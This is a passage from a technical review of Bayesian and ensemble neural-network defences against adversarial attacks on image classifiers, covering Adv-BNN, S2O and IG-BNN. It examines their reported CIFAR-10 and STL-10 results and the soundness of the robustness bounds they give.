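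Adv-BNN may still have a small advantage. Of the two ordinary networks, the retuned one is 9 points less accurate on unaltered images and 3 or 4 points more accurate under attack. Linear interpolation between them gives about 28.5% at the smaller attack budget and 8.3% at the larger one for a network with Adv-BNN's 59.9% on unaltered images. Adv-BNN beats the first figure by roughly 2 points and the second by almost nothing. The version trained on the averaged attack has about the same accuracy on unaltered images as the retuned ordinary network and leads it by 0.6 points at the smaller budget and 2.6 at the larger. Zimmermann thought that a lead this small could come from the choice of training settings. He also averaged the separate gradients, and attacking the averaged prediction is usually stronger, so these leads could shrink.

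Taking 1,000 steps with one draw each did not achieve what averaging did. One likely reason is that PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose that, for a certain pixel, one draw in five gives a gradient of +10 and the rest give −1. The average is +1.2, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. An attack with one draw per step darkens it four times out of five, and taking more steps doesn't correct this.

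The gradient from a single draw of the weights can also be very noisy. Däubener and Fischer measured the gradients of a network with Gaussian weights, trained on Fashion-MNIST without adversarial examples. A rough calculation from their figures gives an angle of about 60° between the gradient of one draw and the average gradient. Averaging 10 draws reduces the angle to about 28°, and averaging 100 reduces it to about 10°.

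Zimmermann left out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 because of problems in the published code, and Liu and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. The 14-point gain therefore has no direct refutation, but a result from Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022) also casts doubt on it. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, they adversarially trained an ordinary VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and measured 49% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031. Interpolating between Liu and colleagues' budgets gives about 37% for their ordinary network and 50% for Adv-BNN at the same budget. The training recipes differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training the ordinary network better could have closed nearly the whole gap, even without a stronger attack on Adv-BNN.

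Feng and colleagues regard Zimmermann's comment as a refutation, and add that any remaining robustness may come from the adversarial training alone. They also cite a 2021 study by Uchendu and colleagues, which combined adversarial training with a Bayesian network and found only small improvements. More recent work hasn't settled the CIFAR-10 question, because the 2025 tests by Arce and colleagues used MNIST.

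### Correlated weights

Adv-BNN treats the weights as independent. Liu and colleagues chose this approximation because it is simple and fast, but acknowledged that it is poor for convolutional networks, where weights in the same filter seem to be highly correlated.

An example with two weights shows how much variation independent Gaussians can miss. Suppose that under the true posterior each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.95. The posterior is then a long, thin ridge, along which the two weights can change together without spoiling the fit. Variational inference with independent Gaussians gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.31, because a wider distribution would put many samples off the ridge. The sampled networks therefore miss most of the variation along the ridge.

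Jin and colleagues also start from correlations between weights, but they use them to train a single network. Their method, S²O, adds a penalty to adversarial training that is meant to make the weights less correlated. They base the penalty on a PAC-Bayes bound on the error under attack, which is tighter when the correlation matrix R has a large determinant and when related matrices have small leading eigenvalues. For two weights with correlation r, the determinant of R is 1 − r² and its largest eigenvalue is 1 + |r|, so the determinant is largest and the eigenvalue smallest at r = 0. The sum of the squared entries of R, 2 + 2r², is also smallest at r = 0 and is much easier to work with, so they penalise that sum.

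They estimate the correlations with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this matrix has 10¹² entries and would fill several terabytes, so they approximate it as a product of two small matrices, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the curvature of the loss at its output. The penalty uses only the activation matrix and is lowest when different units are active on different inputs.

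The penalty is only loosely connected to the bound. Jin and colleagues prove that the squared entries track the terms in the bound only for matrices whose off-diagonal entries are all equal, and rely on simulations for other cases. The experiments in *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the work, apply the penalty only to the last layer. The results are therefore evidence about the regulariser, but provide little evidence on whether the bound explains its effect.

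The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 0.031, without and with the penalty. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, stronger than PGD alone. TRADES penalises changes in the prediction under attack, and AWP also trains against damaging shifts in the weights.

| Network and training | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 52.8 → 55.1 | 47.1 → 48.3 |
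| ResNet-18, TRADES | 53.8 → 55.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 56.8 → 58.3 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| WideResNet, TRADES and AWP | 59.7 → 61.1 | 56.2 → 55.9 |

The penalty usually helps, though it adds about 20% to training time. Part of the gain under PGD tends to disappear under AutoAttack, and in the last row all of it does. For the first network, raising the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the AutoAttack score to 46.5%, below the score with no penalty, although accuracy under PGD stayed above the baseline.

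Gains in the 2026 experiments covered a similar range. For a WideResNet trained with a million generated images, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.0% to 61.4%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs that Jin and colleagues reported in 2022. The gains were 2.2 and 3.4 points for two vision transformers on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. S²O modestly improves ordinary adversarial training, but it produces one fixed network, so it provides no predictive distribution and no mutual information for flagging attacks.

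Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, use randomness without adversarial training. Their network adds noise to its hidden layers and learns which directions should get more noise, guided by a theoretical bound on robustness. They reported state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks.

### Networks around a single peak

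Modelling correlations between weights would let Adv-BNN's samples spread along a ridge, but a single Gaussian would still have only one peak. Every sampled network has weights μ + σz. When σ is small, its gradient is approximately that of the central network, with weights μ, plus zero-mean noise. An attacker who averages over draws removes the noise and is in effect attacking one ordinary network. This would explain why Zimmermann's attack brought Adv-BNN down to about the level of ordinary adversarial training.

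A larger σ doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a weight works well near −1 and near +1 but badly in between. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both values would be centred on zero and would produce many bad networks, so training settles on one side. Covering both sides would give protection only if the networks responded differently to an attack, and they might not. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions, so the network keeps the same weak spots.

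Adv-BNN's objective has no term that rewards such differences. It averages the losses of the individual networks, so a network that fails under attack raises the loss even if the averaged prediction is still correct. In the earlier example of three networks at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.02, the average loss is 1.45, but the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.62. Training on the average loss pushes every network to resist the attack by itself, and only the KL term keeps their weights different. That term measures how far the distribution over weights is from the prior and does not depend on the networks' predictions.

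According to Feng and colleagues, Doan and colleagues observed that adversarial training of this kind may collapse the posterior onto one mode. Doan and colleagues instead train several separate networks and add a term based on information gain, and they compared this method with Adv-BNN.

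## Training several different networks together

Doan and colleagues (2022) replaced Adv-BNN's single Gaussian with ten separate networks. They named the method IG-BNN, after information gain, and trained the networks with Stein variational gradient descent, a general method for approximating a posterior (Liu and Wang, 2016). At a budget of 0.035, IG-BNN kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 31% for ordinary adversarial training. Part of that lead probably comes from a poorly trained baseline, and the attack was weaker than it could have been.

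### The pull and the push

Stein variational gradient descent starts with n particles at random positions and moves them all at once. Particle i moves by

θᵢ ← θᵢ + (η/n) Σⱼ [ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) · ∇ log p(θⱼ | D) + ∇_θⱼ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ]

Here η is the step size and the sum includes particle i itself. The kernel k measures how close two particles are. A common choice is k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖θ − θ′‖²/h), which is 1 when the particles coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls.

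The first term pulls each particle towards weights that fit the data better. Each particle follows a mixture of its own log-posterior gradient and its neighbours', with closer neighbours counting for more. The evidence p(D) does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient. The second term pushes particle i directly away from particle j, and for this kernel it equals (2/h)(θᵢ − θⱼ) · k(θⱼ, θᵢ). With only one particle, the second term is zero and the update becomes ordinary gradient ascent towards one peak.

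As an example, two particles lie on a line at 1 and 2, with h = 1. The posterior is a standard Gaussian, so the gradient at θ is −θ and the peak is at 0. The kernel between the particles is e⁻¹, or 0.37.

| | Particle at 1 | Particle at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Pull | −0.87 | −1.18 |
| Push | −0.37 | +0.37 |
| Total | −1.24 | −0.82 |
| New position, step size 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.92 |
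| New position, separate gradient ascent | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Both particles move towards the peak, but the gap between them widens from 1 to 1.04. Gradient ascent on each particle separately would narrow the gap to 0.90 and eventually bring both particles to 0. With the push, they settle at about ±0.63, where their variance is 0.40. The Gaussian's variance is 1, so even here two particles understate the spread.

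### A training step of IG-BNN

Each step begins with an attack on a batch of images. Ten steps of PGD, each of size 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, follow the average of the ten networks' separate gradients. All ten networks then train on the same attacked images, with the loss

cross-entropy on attacked inputs + λ · | MI(clean input) − MI(attacked input) |

The cross-entropy is the average of the ten networks' separate losses. MI is the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. Doan and colleagues conjecture that a robust model draws the same information from an image and its attacked version, and they use the penalty in a proposition that bounds the robustness gap. They set λ to 5 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on STL-10. The update then applies the pull and the push, with the push multiplied by γ = 0.01. The published update has no prior term, so how far the networks spread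 depends partly on the designer's choice of γ.

If all ten networks are identical, their mutual information is zero on every input, attacked or not, so the penalty vanishes however badly they perform. Doan and colleagues point this out and conclude that the penalty needs a training method that encourages diversity. However, the push towards diversity acts only on the weights. Ten networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can have weights that are far apart and still make identical predictions, which satisfies both the push and the penalty.

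A hypothetical two-class example shows how strongly the penalty favours agreement. Ten networks agree on the clean image, so their mutual information on it is zero. Under attack, each network assigns probability 0.9 to its predicted class.

| Under attack | Cross-entropy | Mutual information | Loss, λ = 5 | Loss, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Nine right, one fooled | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1.06 | 3.25 |
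| Five right, five fooled | 1.20 | 0.37 | 3.04 | 8.57 |
| All ten fooled | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

At the STL-10 setting, the loss is higher when one network is fooled than when all ten are. Training can usually avoid this by correcting the fooled network, which lowers both terms of the loss. But the penalty still discourages the networks from responding differently to an attack, which was the reason for using several. It also shrinks the difference in mutual information between clean and attacked inputs, which makes attacks harder to detect from that score.

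To test their conjecture, Doan and colleagues also trained a network to maximise the difference in mutual information, and it performed worse. This is weak support, because it doesn't show that minimising the difference helps. Their ablation on STL-10 is better evidence.

### Whether the push keeps the networks apart

The push weakens as the number of dimensions grows, and a neural network has millions of weights. Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2017) observed this weakening in *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* and proved upper bounds on the push that shrink as the dimension grows. *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (2022) reports that for a standard Gaussian, whose true variance is 1 in each dimension, the particles' variance was 0.35 in 20 dimensions, 0.12 in 60 and 0.04 in 100.

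A few particles in a large space are all far apart, so with a fixed bandwidth the kernel and the push are both close to zero, as *Variational and Monte Carlo Methods for Bayesian Inversion of Dynamic Subsurface Flow* (2026) explains. IG-BNN resets the bandwidth h at every step to the median distance between its networks and uses the kernel exp(−‖θ − θ′‖²/(2h²)). The kernel for a typical pair therefore stays near e^(−1/2), or 0.61, at any distance. The push still shrinks as the networks move apart, because its length is about 0.61/h.

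Suppose each network has 10 million weights and any two networks typically differ by 0.01 in each weight. The distance between two networks is then about 32. With γ = 0.01, the other nine networks together push each one with a force of about 0.0001, and the gradient of the loss is commonly thousands of times larger.

At this bandwidth, if the ten networks are about equally far apart, the pull on each network gives its own gradient weight 1 and each of the other nine gradients weight 0.61, so about 85% of the total weight goes to gradients computed at other networks' parameters. Hidden units in separately initialised networks don't correspond to one another, so another network's gradient is a poor guide to which parameters to change. Most of this mixture also moves all ten networks by the same amount, which leaves the differences between them unchanged.

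Different starting points probably do more to make the networks differ than the push between them does. In a one-dimensional test with five peaks, *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2021) found that every particle ended at the peak nearest the start. D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel (2021), in *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles*, compared Stein variational ensembles with plain ones on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. Pushing the networks' weights apart did not improve accuracy, which was 85.3% with the push and 85.4% without it. They measured diversity as the networks' disagreement on unfamiliar images divided by their disagreement on ordinary test images. This ratio was 1.48 with the push and 1.53 without it. A version that pushed the networks' outputs apart reached 1.54, barely above the plain ensemble.

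Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, train the networks in an ensemble to have different gradients with respect to the input. This is an appealing idea for defence because PGD follows those gradients. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration on shifted inputs, but these are a much easier test than a deliberate attack.

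### The reported results

Doan and colleagues used the same architectures as Adv-BNN and tested them against a 20-step PGD attack using averaged gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and method | Unaltered | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.3 | 58.3 | 31.1 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN | 79.7 | 64.2 | 37.7 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
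| CIFAR-10, IG-BNN | 83.6 | 75.5 | 50.2 | 26.8 | 16.9 |
| STL-10, adversarial training | 63.2 | 46.7 | 27.4 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| STL-10, Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| STL-10, particles without the penalty | 63.6 | 54.2 | 36.6 | 24.3 | 19.4 |
| STL-10, IG-BNN | 64.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 27.3 |

These figures also include the test of Adv-BNN that was missing from Zimmermann's comment. On CIFAR-10, averaging the gradients lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy at a budget of 0.035 from the original 45.4% to 37.7%. Its lead over adversarial training fell from 14 points to less than 7, and at a budget of 0.07 it scored below adversarial training.

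On STL-10 at a budget of 0.035, replacing the Gaussian with particles added 5 points, and then including the penalty added nearly 12 more. The first step introduced ten separately stored networks, different starting points and the push all at once. Doan and colleagues report no run with the push switched off, so the 5-point gain might come entirely from having an ensemble. The second gain is easier to attribute because only the penalty changed, though the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs.

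IG-BNN is compared with a weak adversarial training baseline, whose figures match those in the Adv-BNN paper wherever both papers report the same budget. Jin and colleagues' ordinary VGG-16 scored 49% at a budget of 0.031. Interpolating between IG-BNN's results gives about 55% at that budget, so its lead over a well-trained single network may be closer to 6 points than 19. The weak baseline is less likely to explain the lead on STL-10, where Zimmermann's retuned network reached only 30.6% at a budget of 0.035 and IG-BNN scored 48.2%.

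### What the attacks could have missed

Doan and colleagues also generated attacks against one particle at a time, at a budget of 0.015, and tested them on the others. Each particle had 0% accuracy on the attacks made against it, while the others classified the same images with high accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that the particles are diverse and that the method works.

An ordinary adversarially trained network keeps 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget. Given the zeros, each particle seems much less robust than the single network it is meant to improve on. One possible cause is that the particles share an attack in training, so none is trained on the perturbation that is worst for it alone. The zeros might also be an artefact, if the test kept only the attacks that had succeeded against their source. If the zeros are real, IG-BNN's robustness depends on its networks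 failing on different perturbations, and an attacker only has to find one perturbation that fools enough of them at once.

The attack also averaged the separate gradients, which weakens it most when the networks have different weak spots. *TREND* (2020) found a related problem in other ensembles, where a single member can dominate the averaged gradient. An attack that gave the members more equal influence raised the success rate by a factor of up to 1.56. Doan and colleagues checked that their attack levels off after 20 steps, but this doesn't show how an attack that followed a better direction would perform.

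The check for obfuscated gradients used the Square attack, which makes random changes to patches of the image and uses only the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.035, IG-BNN kept 78.9% accuracy under this attack and 50.2% under PGD. Lower accuracy under Square than under PGD would have been a clear sign of obfuscated gradients, but the opposite result is much weaker evidence that they are absent. At a budget of 0.07, Square left accuracy at 63.2%, while PGD reduced it to 16.9%, so Square was a weak attack on this defence and could easily miss a problem.

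Two further tests add little. The one-step fast gradient sign method did less damage than PGD, as expected. An ℓ2 version of PGD lowered accuracy only from 83.6% to 83.1%, but the largest perturbation it allowed was 0.07. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about a third of one brightness step.

Other ensemble defences have withstood standard attacks but later proved vulnerable. One of them combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers at several noisy image resolutions, and appeared to keep 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to 11% with attacks adapted to the defence. IG-BNN may well be more robust because it trains on multi-step attacks, but the published tests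 are not enough to determine how much more.

### Ten networks against one

Every PGD step in IG-BNN needs a forward and backward pass through all ten networks. A training batch therefore takes 100 such passes for the attack and roughly 20 more for the update, compared with 11 in total for ordinary adversarial training or Adv-BNN. The kernel adds almost no computation, since ten networks have only 45 pairwise distances. At prediction time, IG-BNN and Adv-BNN both average about ten predictions, but IG-BNN stores ten numbers per weight, while Adv-BNN stores two.

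Larger models tend to be more robust after adversarial training, so some of an ensemble's gain could come from its size. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) controlled for this on CIFAR-10 by comparing a pair of networks with one wider network that had about as many weights. The pair was more robust, but only when the researchers attacked and trained it as a single model, using the loss of the averaged prediction. Adversarially training two networks separately and then combining them did not give the same benefit.

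*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller differences at a budget of 8/255. One adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 51.0% under PGD, five trained together scored 51.7%, and a single ResNet-152 with slightly more weights than the five combined scored 52.3%. Adding networks one at a time, and training each on attacks against the ensemble so far, worked better, raising accuracy from 51.9% with one network to 54.4% with five.

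If five networks add less than a point, size alone is unlikely to explain IG-BNN's gains. The remaining explanations are the weak baseline, the weak attack and a real effect of the penalty. A fair comparison to separate them would give each method about the same computation for training and prediction, and the same tuning effort. It should include a single larger network, ten networks trained separately, and ten trained together without the push, with and without the penalty. The attack should start from several random points and target the loss of the averaged prediction, and each method should be trained several times.

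### Cheaper particles

Ten full copies of a large modern network are often unaffordable. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) repeats only the last layer. Bella, which Doan, Shamsi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)*, keeps one pretrained network and gives each particle a small correction to its weight matrices:

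θᵢ = θ₀ + BᵢAᵢ

The shared matrix θ₀ stays fixed. Bᵢ is tall and thin and Aᵢ is short and wide, so their product is the same size as θ₀ but has few adjustable numbers. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix at rank 4, each particle has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

On CLIP, a pretrained image model, five Bella particles had 1.84 million trainable weights and took up 439 megabytes, compared with 567 million weights and 2,222 megabytes for five full particles. Bella could train 100 particles in 5.2 gigabytes of memory, while training 40 full ones took 48 gigabytes. Both had 97.6% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, but Bella was about one percentage point less accurate on ImageNet.

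The evidence on robustness is thin because the only attack tested was the one-step fast gradient sign method. Full particles and plain ensembles resisted it slightly better than Bella did. Doan, Shamsi and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of those models' weights. Yet by the researchers' measure, Bella's predictions on clean images were at least as diverse as those of the full particles. Diversity on clean images may therefore be a poor predictor of behaviour under attack.

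They also varied the strength of the push between 0.01 and 0.3. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy stayed between 40.7% and 42.5% with no clear trend. At a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, accuracy had already fallen to between 54% and 56%. This steep early fall suggests a multi-step attack would do far more damage.

Recent work on particles has mostly pursued aims other than adversarial training. *Towards understanding Accelerated Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2025) speeds up the method and tests it on regression networks with 50 hidden units. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) uses interacting particles to fine-tune large pretrained models. Arce and colleagues trained on attacks in 2025, but with a Gaussian for each weight rather than particles. IG-BNN's approach has continued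 mainly in malware detection, where Doan's group trained detectors in a similar way.

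## How far an attack can raise the error

Doan and colleagues (2022) support IG-BNN with a proposition that bounds its robustness gap, the amount by which an attack raises the error. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar proposition for a malware detector. Both rest on a correct but loose inequality that holds for any classifier, Bayesian or not. The mutual-information term in the IG-BNN bound makes that bound looser, and a supposedly tighter version in the 2022 paper's appendix is false.

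### Which error the proposition limits

Both papers define risk by drawing one network from the posterior and then drawing a label from that network's class probabilities. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 therefore counts as wrong 10% of the time. To classify an input, the methods instead average the probabilities of all the networks and predict the most probable class.

The difference matters when the classes are nearly tied. Suppose an attack on a two-class problem lowers the average probability of the true class from 0.51 to 0.49. Under the papers' definition, the error rises by 0.02, but the deployed classifier's prediction changes from right to wrong. Measured accuracy can therefore fall a lot even when the gap is small by the proposition's definition.

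### Deriving the bound

Let p be the class probabilities that one network gives for a clean input, and q the probabilities it gives for the attacked version. Draw a label A from p and, independently, a label B from q. If the true label is y, the attack raises the chance of an error by

P(B ≠ y) − P(A ≠ y) = p(y) − q(y)

The attack adds an error only when A is right and B is wrong, and in that case A and B must differ. The increase is therefore at most P(A ≠ B). Because the draws are independent, both labels equal class c with probability p(c)q(c), so

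P(A ≠ B) = 1 − Σ p(c) q(c)

The last step uses Jensen's inequality. The exponential function is convex, so an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. Writing q(c) as exp(log q(c)) gives

Σ p(c) q(c) = Σ p(c) exp(log q(c)) ≥ exp( Σ p(c) log q(c) )

and so the gap for this input is at most

1 − exp( Σ p(c) log q(c) )

The sum in the exponent is minus the cross-entropy between the two predictions. Averaging over inputs and networks, and using Jensen's inequality again to move the average over networks inside the exponential, gives

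|adversarial risk − clean risk| ≤ 1 − E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ exp( E_θ[ Σ p(c) log q(c) ] ) ]

This is the whole proposition in the malware paper, and it is sound. The derivation works for a single fixed network and for any distribution over networks, not only a posterior.

Doan and colleagues write that nobody had formally derived such a bound before. However, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, had published the same chain of inequalities three years earlier. They were studying networks with injected noise, but their theorem covers any classifier that draws its label from a distribution. They also split the cross-entropy into two parts:

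−Σ p(c) log q(c) = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p)

The KL divergence measures how far the attack moves the prediction. The entropy H(p) measures how unsure the network was before the attack, and it accounts for much of the bound's looseness.

### Why the bound is loose

If the attack changes nothing and p and q are both (0.9, 0.1), the gap is zero. Two independent draws still differ with probability 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and applying Jensen's inequality raises the bound to 0.28.

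The bound gets looser with more classes. If a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.64 and each of the others 0.04, the bound allows the error to rise by 76 percentage points even with no attack. If the network gives every class 0.1 whatever the input, no attack can have any effect, but the bound allows a rise of 90 percentage points.

The two labels need not be drawn independently. The gap depends only on p and q, so a proof may pair the draws in any way that preserves each distribution. When p and q are identical, one label can serve as both draws, so they never differ. In general, the smallest achievable probability that the draws differ is the total variation distance, half the sum of |p(c) − q(c)| over the classes. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that if no allowed attack can move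 the prediction by more than some total variation distance, the robustness gap is at most that distance.

They also show how to obtain such a limit in advance. If the classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its input, an attack of ℓ2 length a can raise the error by at most

2Φ( a / 2σ ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a and σ both equal to 0.5, this is 0.38. On CIFAR-10, they report networks with more than 82% accuracy on unaltered images and a guaranteed 45% against attacks of that length.

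Doan and colleagues' bound offers no such guarantee, because it depends on the prediction for the worst attacked input. PGD may not find that input, and a bound computed from a weaker attack would be too low. Anyone who has p, q and the true label y can calculate the gap directly as p(y) − q(y). The bound could still be useful for unlabelled inputs because it doesn't involve y, but total variation distance doesn't involve y either and never gives a looser bound.

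### What the mutual-information term adds

The proposition for IG-BNN has an extra term in the exponent:

1 − E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ exp( E_θ[ Σ p(c) log q(c) ] − λ · | MI(clean) − MI(attacked) | ) ]

Neither λ nor the absolute difference can be negative, so subtracting their product can only lower the exponent, which raises the bound. The inequality still holds, but only because it held without the term, and subtracting any other non-negative quantity would also preserve it. The bound is tightest at λ = 0, where it doesn't depend on the information gain.

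The extra term can raise the bound a lot even when an attack leaves the networks' average prediction unchanged. In an invented example, two networks both give (0.7, 0.3) for a clean image, and an attack moves one to (0.9, 0.1) and the other to (0.5, 0.5). The two changes cancel, so the average is still (0.7, 0.3), but the mutual information rises from 0 to 0.10 nats. The bound is 0.52 without the extra term, 0.71 at λ = 5 and 0.94 at λ = 20, the two values of λ that IG-BNN used in training.

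The other half of the training loss also differs from the bound. The bound contains the cross-entropy between the clean and attacked predictions, −Σ p(c) log q(c), but training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the attacked input, −log q(y). The two are equal if the network is certain of the true label on the clean input, but generally differ otherwise.

The ordinary loss has a simpler justification. A label drawn from q is wrong with probability 1 − q(y), which is at most −log q(y). A low cross-entropy on attacked inputs therefore means a low adversarial risk on those inputs. This argument applies to every form of adversarial training, and it bounds the adversarial risk itself, which is more useful than bounding the gap.

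### The "tighter" bound in the appendix

In the version of December 2023, the appendix goes on from the sound inequality to a bound that Doan and colleagues call tighter. It replaces the cross-entropy with the KL divergence:

1 − E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ exp( −E_θ[ KL(p ‖ q) ] − λ · | MI(clean) − MI(attacked) | ) ]

The mistake is a reversed inequality. The valid upper bound has the form 1 − exp(r), where r = −KL(p ‖ q) − H(p) for a single network. Replacing r with something smaller is allowed because it raises the bound. Dropping H(p) makes r larger and lowers the bound, which nothing in the proof justifies.

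A single network is enough for a counterexample. Suppose it predicts p = (0.5, 0.5) on the clean input and q = (0.6, 0.4) on the attacked one, and the second class is the true one. The attack raises the chance of error from 0.5 to 0.6, a gap of 0.10. The KL divergence is 0.0204, so the formula allows a gap of only 0.02. Changing λ does not raise this limit, because a single network has no disagreement and so its mutual information is zero on both inputs.

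With several networks, the mutual-information term is meant to make up for the missing entropy, but the proof's definitions make λ depend on the input. λ must equal the average entropy of the clean predictions divided by the rise in mutual information under attack. If the average entropy is 0.3, a rise of 0.1 gives a λ of 3, and a rise of 0.01 gives a λ of 30. If the attack lowers the mutual information, λ is negative, which the proposition rules out. When the rise is positive and λ is set correctly for each input, the formula simplifies to the valid bound from which the derivation began. The formula is unproven when λ is fixed at 5 or 20.

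Two standard inequalities do limit the gap in terms of the KL divergence, because they limit the total variation distance:

Pinsker: √( KL(p ‖ q) / 2 )

Bretagnolle–Huber: √( 1 − exp( −KL(p ‖ q) ) )

The second limit is the square root of the appendix's formula without its mutual-information term. That formula's value lies between 0 and 1, so taking the square root increases it, from 0.02 to 0.142 in the counterexample. Pinsker's inequality gives 0.101, barely above the true gap. Both limits are concave in the KL divergence, so they still hold after averaging over networks and inputs.

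The table compares the formulas on three invented predictions by one network. The first class is the true one in the last row.

| Clean | Attacked | Actual gap | Sound bound | Appendix formula | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.101 | 0.142 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

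The appendix's formula exceeds the gap in the last row, but a valid bound must do so in every case. The original bound is the tightest valid one in that row, so it isn't always the worst choice. Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter KL limit than Bretagnolle–Huber up to a divergence of 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). Pinsker's limit reaches 1 at 2 nats and becomes useless, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) explains, while the Bretagnolle–Huber limit always stays below 1.

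### What this means for the two methods

On STL-10 at a budget of 0.035, adding IG-BNN's penalty reduced the difference between clean and attacked accuracy from 27 to 16 points. Doan and colleagues plot this kind of reduction and say that it corroborates their proof. It is evidence that the penalty helped in that experiment, but the proof gives no reason to expect that it would. The penalty may help because matching the mutual information on clean and attacked inputs makes the predictions less sensitive to perturbations. TRADES encourages this more directly by penalising changes in the prediction itself.

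The malware paper omits the mutual-information term from both the proposition and the training loss, so its stated bound avoids these problems. The bound limits the gap between the risk on attacked inputs and the risk on clean ones but doesn't make it zero, so Doan, Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two risks are now the same. In their tests on a large malware dataset, accuracy on malware fell from 95.5% without an attack to 23.1% at the largest attack budget.

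Both papers also assume that clean and attacked inputs have similar distributions, and call this assumption mild. The sound derivation does not use it, and it would not make the bound small, because adversarial inputs are a problem precisely when a small change to the input causes a large change in the prediction.

### Why this is not a generalisation bound

A generalisation bound depends on the size of the training sample, and it usually holds only with a stated probability, because a sample can be unrepresentative. The robustness-gap proposition includes neither a sample size nor a confidence level. When it is computed on the training set, it limits the gap only on that set.

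A ten-class network could memorise its training images so that it gives the correct label with certainty anywhere within the attack budget of a training image, and gives every class probability 0.1 elsewhere. This network is wrong 90% of the time on new images far from the training set, even though the gap and the bound are both zero on the training set.

Doan, Yang and colleagues say that improving generalisation is not their focus. Pinot and colleagues cover generalisation in a separate theorem, where part of the bound shrinks as the sample grows.

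### Distance to the decision boundary

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, describe the damage from an attack geometrically. They consider two classes, a classifier f that gives each input one definite label, and an attacker who can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of at most r. They compare risks with the lowest clean risk any classifier could achieve, which is above zero whenever some inputs are truly ambiguous. A classifier's ordinary excess risk is its clean risk minus this minimum, and its adversarial excess risk is its adversarial risk minus the same minimum.

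The boundary susceptibility probability is the chance that a random input has a point within distance r to which f gives the other label. In other words, it is the chance that the attacker can reach the other side of the decision boundary. For every classifier and every distribution of inputs and labels,

½ (ordinary excess + susceptibility) ≤ adversarial excess ≤ ordinary excess + susceptibility

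The proof treats each input separately. If f gives the same label to every point the attacker can reach from an input, the attack has no effect and the excess is the ordinary one. If the attacker can reach both labels, they can force an error whatever the true label is, so the loss is 1. The best possible classifier has an error of at most one half on any input, so the excess in this second case is between one half and 1. Averaging over all inputs gives the result.

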